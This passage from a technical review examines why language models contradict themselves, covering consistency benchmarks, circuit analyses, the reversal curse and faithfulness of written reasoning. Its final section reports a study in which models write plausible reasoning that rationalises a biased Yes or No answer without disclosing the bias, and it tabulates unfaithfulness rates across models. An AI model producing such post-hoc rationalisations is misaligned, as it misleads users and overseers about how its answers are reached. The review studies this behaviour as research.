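Run-to-run variation is another baseline. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, rewrote the rules in logic problems without changing their meaning. Three models changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems, about 20 percentage points more than when they answered the original problems twice.

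To test whether the rewritten problems were harder, Liu and colleagues compared two sets of rewrites. From one set to the other, OpenAI's o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%. They take the similarity of these figures as evidence that difficulty was not the main cause, but it shows only that the two sets were about equally hard, because the figures must be equal whenever a model is equally accurate on both. How often a model's answers differ between the sets is more informative. Qwen3-Next-80B gave different answers on 19.2% of problems, compared with 2.6% for repeated runs on identical problems.

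### From paraphrases to sets of statements

Older datasets tested simpler relations. ParaRel (Elazar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model completed different phrasings of the same fact with the same word. BeliefBank (Kassner and colleagues, 2021) contains 12,525 facts about everyday things, linked by constraints under which one fact implies or excludes another. *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) used claims built with "and", "or" and "not" instead of paraphrases.

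*LogiConBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast now exceed 95% accuracy on earlier datasets, and it introduces a harder one with 280,000 problems. A program generates the problems from a graph in which the nodes are statements and the links are logical relations. Starting from a statement *p*, the program adds "not *p*", "*p* and *q*" and "*p* or *q*", then expands the new nodes in the same way. It picks two to five statements that lie close together in the graph and follows the links between them to record which combinations of true and false are possible. Templates turn the formulas into English.

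Consider three statements:

1. The lamp is on or the radio is off.
2. The lamp is on.
3. The fan is on and the lamp is off.

Three statements have 2³ = 8 combinations of truth values. If statement 2 is true, statement 1 must be true and statement 3 false, which leaves one combination. If statement 2 is false, the other two can each be true or false, depending on the radio and the fan, which leaves four. Five of the eight combinations are therefore consistent.

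One LogiConBench task gives the model a single combination and asks whether it is contradictory. The best models get about 85% to 95% of these right. A harder task asks for a list of all the consistent combinations, and the benchmark scores the lists in two ways. Exact accuracy is the share of problems on which the list matches the key completely. The more lenient F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of listed combinations that are in the key, with recall *R*, the share of the key that the model listed:

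F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model that listed four of the five combinations above and nothing else would have *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.8. Its F1 score would be 0.89, but the problem would count as a failure under exact accuracy.

GPT-5 had the highest exact accuracy, averaging 34% when the prompt included three worked examples with their reasoning. It scored 41.3% with two statements, 50.5% with three, 29.9% with four and 15.5% with five. Its F1 scores were between 0.71 and 0.83, so most of its lists were partly right.

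Most of this difficulty comes from the number of judgments involved, since five statements have 32 combinations. On the single-combination task, GPT-5 was right 89.7% of the time with five statements. If it made 32 independent judgments at that rate, it would get them all right in about 3% of problems. It actually scored 15.5%, so the low score can be explained without any special weakness at making lists.

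The answer key may also contain errors. The version of the paper submitted for review works through three formulas with the same structure as the lamp example. One of the five combinations it lists as consistent is impossible, because it makes statement 2 true and statement 1 false. The list also omits a possible combination, in which only statement 1 is true. This may be a misprint.

The labelling method, as the paper describes it, has a more general problem because it checks only the links on the path between the chosen statements. For the statements *p*, "*p* or *q*" and "*p* or not *q*", the links from *p* allow all three to be false, but that would require *q* to be both true and false. If the released data include such cases, a model could lose marks for a correct list, and the 34% would understate GPT-5's ability.

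### Points on a line and family trees

Lin and colleagues measure how far a model's answers are from any coherent ordering. They ask the model to compare every pair of objects, in both directions. For example, they ask which of two people came earlier and draw an arrow from the earlier person to the later one, based on the model's answer. If the answers are coherent, the objects can be ordered so that every arrow points forward. A loop, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, makes this impossible.

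For *N* objects, the score is the number of arrows that point backward, divided by the largest number that could point backward in the best order:

score = backward arrows / (*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

Suppose a model gives the looped answers about A, B and C, and repeats them when the questions are reversed. This produces six arrows, two for each pair. In the order A, B, C, the two arrows from C to A point backward, so the score is 2/3, or 67%. A model that always said the first-named object came earlier would contradict itself on every pair and score 100%. Finding the best order is very slow for large sets, so Lin and colleagues use an approximation that can overstate the inconsistency but can't understate it.

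DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.1% on 20 recent public figures and 9.5% on 20 figures from earlier centuries. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3-235B scored 63.0% and 57.1% on the same sets, worse than the 27.0% and 25.9% scored by the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

On the positions of US cities, Llama-3-8B had an inconsistency score of 82.2% for east and west but 25.5% for north and south. Lin and colleagues attribute such differences to negative longitudes, since models often misjudge which of −82° and −91° is further east. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always reversed east and west would give answers that fit a mirror image of the map, and it would score 0%. To score 82.2%, a model must get some comparisons right and others wrong, or contradict itself when the question is reversed.

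In the family-tree test, the prompt gives 10 facts about 11 people in four generations, and the model has to infer the other relationships. Because the facts determine the answers, the score is an ordinary error rate, which was 2.0% for o4-mini, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 68.6% for Llama-3-8B. Some errors were also contradictions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as a great-grandfather of one relative and a grandmother of another.

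Lin and colleagues checked the ordering scores with an energy-based method, which places the objects on a line and moves them until they fit the model's answers as well as possible. If *x*ᵢ is the position of object *i*, an answer that *i* comes before *j* adds this penalty:

E = max(0, 1 + *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)

The penalty is zero if *j* is at least one unit to the right of *i*. With A, B and C at positions 0, 1 and 2, the answers "A before B" and "B before C" have no penalty, while "C before A" has a penalty of 1 + 2 − 0 = 3. The program shifts the positions step by step to reduce the total penalty. The final positions give a coherent order, and the score again counts the answers that conflict with it.

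Scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.98, so they largely agree about which models are inconsistent. But the energy-based score for DeepSeek-V2-16B reached 112%. A score above 100% means that more than half of the answers conflict with the program's final order. Reversing that order would leave fewer than half in conflict, so the program had not found the best fit.

### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

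The probabilities that a model gives to single words may contradict each other even when the model never states a contradiction. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* tests for this with a suite called PROBCT. Under its implication constraint, if "dog" is a valid completion of "A Golden Retriever is a …", then "mammal" must be valid too. PROBCT also tests transitivity, negation and two kinds of mutual exclusivity, one of them about places.

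The raw probability of a word is a poor measure of whether the word is valid, because several good continuations have to share the total. PROBCT therefore multiplies the odds of each word by an estimate of the number of plausible alternatives. It then treats the adjusted probabilities as independent and calculates the probability that the constraint holds. An implication fails only when the first completion is valid and the second is not, so if their adjusted probabilities are *p*₁ and *p*₂:

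P(constraint holds) = 1 − *p*₁(1 − *p*₂)

An implication is easy to satisfy by chance, since three of the four combinations of true and false obey it. The score ρ corrects for this by comparing the result with P₀, the probability when every *p* is 0.5:

ρ = (P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

For an implication, P₀ is 0.75. A model with *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₂ = 0.9 has P = 0.92 and ρ = 0.68. If *p*₂ falls to 0.5, P is 0.6 and ρ is −0.6, which is worse than chance. A second metric, constraint accuracy, is the share of examples in which P exceeds P₀.

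The suite covers 12 pretrained models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, all tested before any fine-tuning. The larger models did worse on implications. Constraint accuracy fell from 79.7% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45.2% for the largest. The paper traces this to larger models' stronger preference for the specific word ("dog") over the general one ("mammal"). This preference may reflect how people write more than what a model represents as true, since people seldom describe a pet as a mammal. A model can also satisfy an implication by giving the first completion a low probability, so a model that encodes little information about dogs may pass.

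Accuracy on negation was between 15.9% and 23.1% for all 12 models. The negation constraint requires exactly one of "is a dog" and "is not a dog" to be valid, and a model passes only when one adjusted probability is above 0.5 and the other is below it. A model that assigns 0.4 to the true statement and 0.05 to the false one fails, even though it gives the true statement a much higher probability.

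The adjustment can determine the test result in such cases. In the paper's example, a small model gives "airplane" a raw probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", with about 53 plausible alternatives. The formula turns this into about 0.23, which would fail the test, but the paper gives 0.58, which would pass. The paper reports that its overall findings were stable across the adjustment settings tested.

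### Defects that can look like inconsistency

Some apparent contradictions come from ambiguous questions. If half the windows in a house are open, many people would reject both "the windows are open" and "the windows are not open". A test that requires opposite answers would count this as a contradiction. *Neither True nor False* (2026), a study of plural statements like these, counts rejecting both separately from accepting both. With one of its prompts, Llama-3.1-8B almost never accepted both statements but rejected both in 92% of cases, all of which a test requiring opposite answers would have counted as contradictions.

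Faulty paraphrases cause similar errors. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a premise that mentions "my car" and the conclusion "I own a car". If a program replaces "car" with the broader word "vehicle" only in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows. A model that changes its answer from "Yes" to "Unknown" is right, but a test that requires matching answers would mark it as inconsistent.

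Hand-checked questions can have subtler faults. In CRTBench, the passive version of "Is the ground wet?" is "Is the ground made wet?", which could be a question about causes. For the statement that cats are mammals, the reformulation labelled "contrapositive" asks whether someone who denied it would be incorrect. That is a fair test of consistency, but it isn't a contrapositive, because the original has no "if" part. The 72.4% for GPT-5.4-mini therefore covers a mixture of changes, so it is weaker evidence of a specific problem with contraposition than the label suggests.

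The program that reads the answers can also make mistakes. This was a minor problem in CRTBench, where only five of Gemini's replies were unreadable. In LogiConBench, Grok 4 Fast judged 95.7% of single combinations of two statements correctly, but only 13.3% of its lists for two statements were in the required format. Its recorded exact accuracy on those lists was only 20.4%, which may reflect formatting errors as much as errors in logic. That accuracy is still higher than the share of lists in the required format, so the benchmark can't have applied the same formatting rule to both figures.

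Models that reason at length can reach the token limit before they give an answer. Zhou and colleagues' software retries such cases, raising the limit from 8,192 tokens to as many as 65,536, and leaves out any reply it still can't read. Leaving these replies out prevents false contradictions, but it can make a model look more consistent than it is if the unreadable replies are mostly to the hardest questions.

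## How models represent information and read out answers

Even with balanced training data, a model can contradict itself on an easy question because of how it processes the wording. It turns the question into an internal representation, then turns that representation into an answer in a step called readout. Either step can fail. Two questions with the same meaning may produce different representations, or the model may hold the right information but produce it only for some wordings.

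### Rewording a hypothesis

*Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) tested whether natural language inference (NLI) models keep their answers when only the wording of the hypothesis changes. For example, a premise about beads of perspiration on a man's brow entails "Sweat built up upon his face", so it should also entail "The sweat had built up on his face". The six models were versions of BART, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, all fine-tuned on the MultiNLI dataset and much smaller than today's chatbots.

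For each model, Arakelyan and colleagues kept only the examples it had labelled correctly, so any change of label would be an error. Another language model then reworded the hypotheses. Because rewording can change the meaning, they kept a new wording only if the NLI model being tested predicted that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. Each hypothesis had five such rewordings. Two people checked 100 pairs and marked 99% of them as equivalent.

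The relaxed fooling rate is the share of the *n* examples in which at least one rewording changes the label:

r = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[M(pᵢ, hᵢʲ) ≠ M(pᵢ, hᵢ) for at least one *j*]

Here M(p, h) is the label the model gives to premise p and hypothesis h, and hᵢʲ is the *j*-th rewording of hᵢ. The strict fooling rate counts only changes between entailment and contradiction, except on neutral examples, where it counts every change because neutral has no opposite label.

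The relaxed rate averaged 12.92% on MultiNLI and 23.71% on SNLI and ANLI, two datasets that the models had not trained on. An example counts toward this rate if just one of five rewordings changes its label, although the paper's abstract calls the figures losses in performance. A single rewording picked at random would change the label in 2.6% to 12.9% of MultiNLI examples. Guessing also explains part of the higher average on SNLI and ANLI. The models' accuracy on ANLI was only 27% to 53% with three possible labels, so many of their correct answers there were probably lucky guesses that a small change could easily overturn.

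Arakelyan and colleagues conclude from a strict rate of 6.58% on MultiNLI that more than half of the changes went to the opposite label, but the neutral examples inflate that figure. Among examples labelled entailment, the relaxed rate was 13.41% and the strict rate was 2.78%, so only about one in five of the affected examples ever flipped to contradiction.

The filter makes this a test of consistency as well as accuracy. If a model labels two hypotheses as equivalent but labels only one of them as entailed by the premise, at least one of its labels is wrong. The filter also rules out the explanation that the model treated the two wordings as different in meaning when comparing them directly. It does not show why the answer changed when the premise was included. The new wording may have produced a slightly different representation, or the example may have been a borderline case where any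 small change could alter the answer. The models were less confident on the rewordings that changed their answers, which fits the second possibility but doesn't rule out the first.

Arakelyan's thesis groups this work with a study of faint image noise that can change a classifier's answer. The study varied how much an attacker knew about a target model and measured how well noise designed on a substitute model worked on the target.

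### Tracing a judgment through the network

Researchers separate representation from readout by changing the numbers inside a model and observing the effect on its answer. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token and update it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each hidden state separately. The activation of an attention head or MLP is its output on a particular input. A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers have shown, by intervening on it, to carry out a particular behaviour.

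*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits in models that grade text. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-12B compared two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked only whether they were similar. This is a mild case because 3 is the middle of the scale, but only the answer format had changed.

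The study covered five open models: Gemma-3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The five tasks were grammar judgment (CoLA), natural language inference (MultiNLI), sentence similarity (STS-B), rating chatbot responses (RewardBench) and classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews.

Their main tool, attribution patching, works as follows:

1. Write two prompts of equal length that deserve different ratings, one "clean" and one "corrupted", and run the model on both.
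2. Calculate the expected rating, EV = Σ *r* · P(*r*). A model that gives 3 a probability of 0.6 and 4 a probability of 0.4 has an expected rating of 3.4.
3. For each connection from a sending component S to a receiving component R, estimate how much the expected rating depends on the difference between the two runs: score = (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R. The gradient ∇R measures how strongly the expected rating responds to a small change at R.
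4. Keep the connections with the highest scores.

If a sender's activation is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 rating points. The formula estimates the effects of all connections with one backward pass, while actually swapping the activations would require a separate run for each connection.

Because the scores are approximations, Feldhus and colleagues checked them by restoring the highest-scoring connections in the corrupted run to their clean values. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating, while restoring random connections recovered almost none. The exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on RewardBench and Yelp, where recovery stayed near zero, and Llama on MultiNLI and Yelp.

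They then traced a second circuit for the same examples, this time with yes-or-no answers. They call the overlap between the two circuits the latent evaluator and the parts found in only one circuit the task formatters. On the grammar task, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B belonged to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the classification circuit. Any two circuits might overlap, though, so they needed further evidence that the shared part does the judging.

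### Removing and transplanting the shared part

Feldhus and colleagues ablated, or disabled, components of the shared part by setting their outputs to zero. The models' ratings collapsed as more components were disabled. To check whether the models had lost other abilities too, they also tested them on factual questions and compared the results with those after disabling an equal number of random components. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the shared part and to 20% without the random components. On almost every test, three of the other models also lost less knowledge without the shared part than without the random components.

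This comparison is lenient because random removal left Qwen2.5-7B no better than chance on four-option questions, and a fall from 78% to 48% is still large. In Gemma-3-12B, by contrast, removing the shared part did more damage than random removal. It lowered accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after random removal. Disabling only the model's three shared attention heads lowered accuracy to 63%, while disabling three random heads had no effect. In this model, the components that judge text evidently also help to answer factual questions.

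In the last test, activation transfer, Feldhus and colleagues ran a model on a prompt that deserved five stars and recorded the shared part's activations. They then ran the model on a classification prompt that it would normally answer "No", replacing the shared part's activations with the recorded ones. If the shared part carries the judgment, the answer should change to "Yes" (or "Entailment" on MultiNLI). The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

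| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| MultiNLI | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Yelp | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| RewardBench | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

The transfer worked almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B, and the model never answered "5", so the later components had translated the judgment into the format the new prompt required. In 16 of the 24 combinations, however, fewer than half the answers changed. Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to the task formatters. On MultiNLI, for example, the model must choose among three labels, and the transplanted signal may be too weak to make any one of them the top choice.

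The paper acknowledges another possible reading, that the "shared" activations in these cases are themselves specific to one format. It counters that smaller interventions still worked. Changing the output of one attention head in Gemma-3-12B along a single direction moved the lake rating from 3 to 4. Even so, an account that attributes successful transfers to the evaluator and failed ones to the formatter is hard to refute. The evidence for a stable judgment with a fragile readout is strong for Qwen2.5-7B but much weaker for the other models, including the one that produced the lake example. Also, a circuit that carries a judgment does not necessarily explain the errors in that judgment.

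### Paraphrase flips in a medical model

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, traced one contradiction to a unit smaller than a circuit. They studied MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. Rephrasing flipped its answers to 23 of 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays (14.6%), but only 0.16% of all pairs of original and rephrased questions in the wider benchmark showed such a flip.

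An answer's margin is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". For one X-ray, the answer to "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) had a margin of 8.75, a confident Yes, while the answer to "Is pleural fluid present?" had a margin of −0.625, a narrow No.

To find the source of the difference, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. At layer 17, Feature 3818 was 0 for the original question and 268 for the paraphrase. When they subtracted the feature's contribution from the paraphrase's hidden state, the margin rose from −0.625 to 2.0 and the answer returned to Yes. This increase recovered 28% of the 9.375 difference in margin between the two questions, compared with an average of 8% for ten randomly chosen features.

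The feature therefore influenced this answer, but most of the shift had other causes, and Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the intervention on only one case. It is also unclear what the feature represents. In a test with another X-ray, the feature was strong for questions about whether a finding was present and zero for questions about whether a doctor could rule it out. Both pleural questions are about presence, yet the feature was zero for one of them.

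Sadanandan and Behzadan then trained small sets of added weights to make the answers to paraphrases match. When the training rewarded only agreement, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question. When it also rewarded accuracy, the share of flipped questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.2% to 82.3%. These weights were in layers 15 to 19, around the suspicious feature. In a comparison on other questions, weights in those layers reduced the average difference in margin by 80%, but weights in layers 0 to 10 reduced it by 86%, so the feature may be a late sign of a difference that arises earlier in the network.

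### Facts that only some wordings retrieve

The models in these studies can answer both questions, but their answers disagree. A model may also have learned a fact but be unable to produce it when the question takes an unfamiliar form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, isolated this problem by training two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on invented countries and capitals.

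In the first stage, two copies of a model were trained on the same 1,000 facts. One copy's training data contained them only as plain statements ("The capital of A is B"), while the other's contained them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Both could then complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts they were tested on. Given "- Capital of X:", a form that was in neither copy's training data, the statement-only copy was right 0.0% of the time and the other copy 97.7%. Training the statement-only copy four times as long made no difference.

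The two copies had learned the new facts equally well, so the gap must come from what they had learned earlier about answering. Even practice with wrong capitals in another form raised accuracy on "- Capital of X:" to 63.9%, and practice with currencies raised it to 90.0%.

Jang and colleagues located the difference in the hidden state just before the answer. They ran the statement-only copy on the list form and replaced this one state with the state from the familiar statement. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%, whereas a random state of the same size had no effect. In another experiment, they changed the state only while the model was learning the new facts. Afterwards, accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3% instead of 2.4%.

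Training on several forms did not help with every wording. For "X's capital is", accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%, and for one longer paraphrase it fell from 89.5% to 80.1%. The models in the study were all small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and large models are trained on common facts in many more forms. The problem seems most likely to persist for rare facts, which may appear in only one or two wordings.

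### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" from its training data often can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is". Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. Models can usually make the inference when the first sentence is in the prompt instead.

The failure becomes a contradiction when the model gives a wrong name instead of answering that it doesn't know. If it answers that Tom's wife is Mary and that Mary's husband is Peter, the two answers cannot both be true of the same marriage. The test is fair only if the answer to the reversed question follows from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the names in "A is B" is not always valid. For example, "A is the father of B" implies "B is the child of A", not "B is the father of A".

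Models often store a fact but can recall it in only one direction. For example, a model may be able to name a person's parent but not a parent's child. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) uses the direction that works to label training data. In this example, the method takes a fixed list of possible children and uses the model to score how well each one fits, working from child to parent. Labels chosen this way were more accurate than those from the model's reverse answers.

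### Training in one direction

The simplest explanation is that next-token prediction on "Tom's wife is Mary" raises the probability of Mary given Tom but does not directly change the probability of Tom given Mary. If two tokens appear in only one order during training, the weights for the other order hardly change. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves this for simplified models and finds the same asymmetry in deeper ones.

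*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar proof for a one-layer transformer. Suppose the model learns that Alice's husband is Bob and that Carol's husband is Dan. Training creates strong weights from Alice to Bob and from Carol to Dan. The weights from Bob to Alice and from Bob to Carol stay equal, so when asked for Bob's wife, the model gives Alice and Carol the same score.

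A model might also fail because it has not learned that "father of" and "son of" are inverses. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated this possibility from the effect of word order. They trained models from scratch on invented families in which the parents and children in the test facts were all male. After the model has read "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the order from A to B, while "Who is the father of B?" uses the original relation but reverses the order.

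The models scored above 95% on questions that needed the inverse relation in the familiar order, and did far worse when the order was reversed. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap, although they have no separate inverse to learn. For people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders, the gap almost disappeared. Word order therefore explains these failures better than a failure to learn the relations. Zhu and colleagues mostly report single training runs on text built from templates, and they did not test for the gap in models with ordinary pretraining.

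Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the direct role of the training signal. They hid parts of each sentence and trained models to fill them in, which includes predicting the first name from the second. One such model correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about fictional celebrities. The score fell to 0% when the first name was never hidden during training, so the model never had to predict it. The same happened on two other datasets.

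This agrees with what *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls the factorisation account, in which the curse depends on which tokens a model learns to predict from which others. Diffusion language models should then be less vulnerable, because they learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of working from left to right. Zhu and colleagues trained a small diffusion model whose accuracy was almost the same in both directions. But *DiffER* (2026) reports that a diffusion model's accuracy still collapsed on directly reversed questions. It attributes this to training data that favour one direction, too few examples of inverse relations, and a tendency to process the pieces of a name separately.

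### The binding account

One-directional training explains why a model lacks practice on a particular reversed fact, but not why it fails to learn a general rule from the other facts it has seen in both directions. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that transformers can learn the rule but have trouble recognising that it applies to the same people.

In the main experiment, each person and relation had its own embedding, a list of adjustable numbers, instead of a name made of tokens. There were six pairs of inverse relations. The model was trained on both directions of every fact about one group of people and only one direction of each fact about a second group, then tested on the missing directions.

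Ordinary transformers did well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking, so a model that ranked the correct answer first on one question and second on another would score 0.75. Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained models in the usual way. Accuracy on the reversed facts was 0.0%, regardless of network depth.

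The test facts appeared in only one direction in both experiments, so one-directional training can't be enough to cause the reversal curse. This doesn't conflict with the 0% that Coda-Forno and colleagues found, because Wang and Sun's models had practice in producing most of the names they were tested on. With six pairs of relations and a random choice of direction, most people in their data would have been the answer to some other question.

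Wang and Sun propose two reasons why names cause trouble. The first is inconsistent representation. The model builds one representation of Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name as the subject of a question, and another in its upper layers when it predicts her name as an answer. If training does not link the two, the model cannot use what it learns about Mary as an answer when she is the subject.

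The other is entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs the representation of another. Suppose a layer represents two people as *a* and *b*, and that the units feeding into this layer have activations α for the first person and β for the second. If *L* is the training loss and η the size of the training step, one step changes *a* by:

Δ*a* = −η‖α‖² ∂*L*/∂*a* − η(αᵀβ) ∂*L*/∂*b*

The first term is the intended change to *a*. The second is a change intended for *b* that spills over into *a*, and its size depends on αᵀβ, the overlap between the two sets of activations. If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² = 2 and αᵀβ = 1, so *a* receives the correction meant for *b* at half the weight of its own. If β were (0, 0, 1), the overlap would be zero and nothing would spill over. Representations of people with similar names tend to share active units, so they interfere more. The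 formula treats the activations as fixed and describes only one layer, but Wang and Sun expect the distortions to build up over several layers.

They tested both ideas by changing the network. To make representations consistent, they trained it to predict the representation of the answer instead of its tokens. This greatly improved results on reversed facts, although the gain shrank in deeper networks and when more people shared a first name or surname. To reduce entanglement, they added a memory layer that in effect gives each name its own slot, which improved the results further. Adding only the memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not help, so inconsistency seems to be the greater obstacle.

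These remedies depend on knowledge the experimenters supplied. They had to specify where in the network each person's representation would form, and the memory layer works only if each person has exactly one name, which no one else shares. Wang and Sun present their account as a conjecture. Their experiments show that these changes can overcome the curse in small models, but do not show that the same two faults cause it in a large model trained on the web.

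### Reversal without reversed facts

Ma and colleagues reduced the reversal curse without changing the network or reversing any facts. They added sentences that state an identity, a technique other researchers had used for questions that need two facts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples, with text such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model then answered about 50% of questions like "The wife of Bob is?", compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone.

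With "The name of Alice is Alice" in place of the second kind of sentence, the model never learned to reverse the facts. It often copied the name in the question and said that Bob's wife was Bob. The successful version trains the model to produce "Alice" after the word "wife", which fits the finding that the model must be trained to predict a name. The plainer version also trains the model to predict "Alice", so this training is not enough on its own.

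The model correctly answered nearly 100% of the reversed questions when each name was a single token, such as "34", about 50% when each name had two tokens, and about 10% when each had three. This supports Wang and Sun's view that the difficulty lies partly in combining a name's tokens into one representation.

A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store each direction separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the hidden states for a fact and its reverse in models that had learned to answer both. The hidden states remained far apart, and a simple classifier could not tell whether a step between hidden states led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. This suggests separate storage, although the method could miss a more complicated link between the two directions.

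Editing a fact can also make a model's separate entries for it inconsistent. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* describes earlier work in which an edit changed the model's answer in one direction but not in reverse. If a developer changed the name of Tom's wife from Mary to Anna, the model could answer that Tom's wife is Anna and still name Tom as Mary's husband.

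## When the written reasoning does not produce the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning can recall a fact in familiar wording, then use it to answer a question worded in an unfamiliar way. This could prevent some contradictions, but only if the answer depends on the written reasoning. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Reasoning can look sensible and still be unfaithful, for example if the model would have answered Yes whatever it wrote.

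### Reversed comparison questions

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning using 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, like the pair about the Ajay River. Each pair compares two items on one of 29 properties, such as the release dates of films or the latitudes of US counties. The researchers chose fairly obscure items and discarded pairs that a language model classified as ambiguous. They prompted each model to reason step by step before answering and sampled 10 responses per question.

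A model that doesn't know the facts may contradict itself simply by guessing. A pair therefore counts as unfaithful only if it meets three criteria:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points, so at least 15 of the 20 responses give the same answer.
2. The model leans towards Yes or No on that type of question, with a share of Yes answers at least 5 points away from 50%.
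3. The question it gets wrong more often is the one whose correct answer goes against this leaning.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the river question correctly in 99% of attempts and the salt-flat question in at most 37%, which meets the first criterion. The correct answer to the salt-flat question is Yes, so the pair counts only if Gemini tends to answer No to questions of this type. A model that answered both questions wrong every time would not count, because its accuracy on each would be zero.

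Arcuschin and colleagues call the suspected cause implicit post-hoc rationalization. The type of question biases the model towards Yes or No, and the model then writes reasons for that answer without mentioning the bias.

The table gives the percentage of unfaithful pairs for 15 models, counting three settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet separately, and for a Llama model that had only been pretrained. Each of the last two columns gives the share of a model's unfaithful pairs that show one common pattern. A pair can show both patterns, and a dash marks models with fewer than 30 unfaithful pairs.

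| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) | Altered facts (%) | Switched arguments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | 51.2 | 78.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 | 76.2 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50 | 99.1 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 3.25 | 73.0 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 | 35.8 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09 | 88.2 | 41.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 | 14.3 | 7.9 |
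| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 | 68.3 | 21.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04 | – | – |

The lowest rate, 0.04%, represents two pairs. It is low partly because Claude was cautious. With 1,024 thinking tokens, it gave no clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that figure fell to 6.5%, and the model sometimes invented reasons for a Yes or No instead.

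Chance explains some of the unfaithful pairs. If a model guessed at random on a pair, at least 15 of its 20 answers would agree about 4% of the time, and about half of those cases would be in the direction of its leaning. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore sampled 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria.

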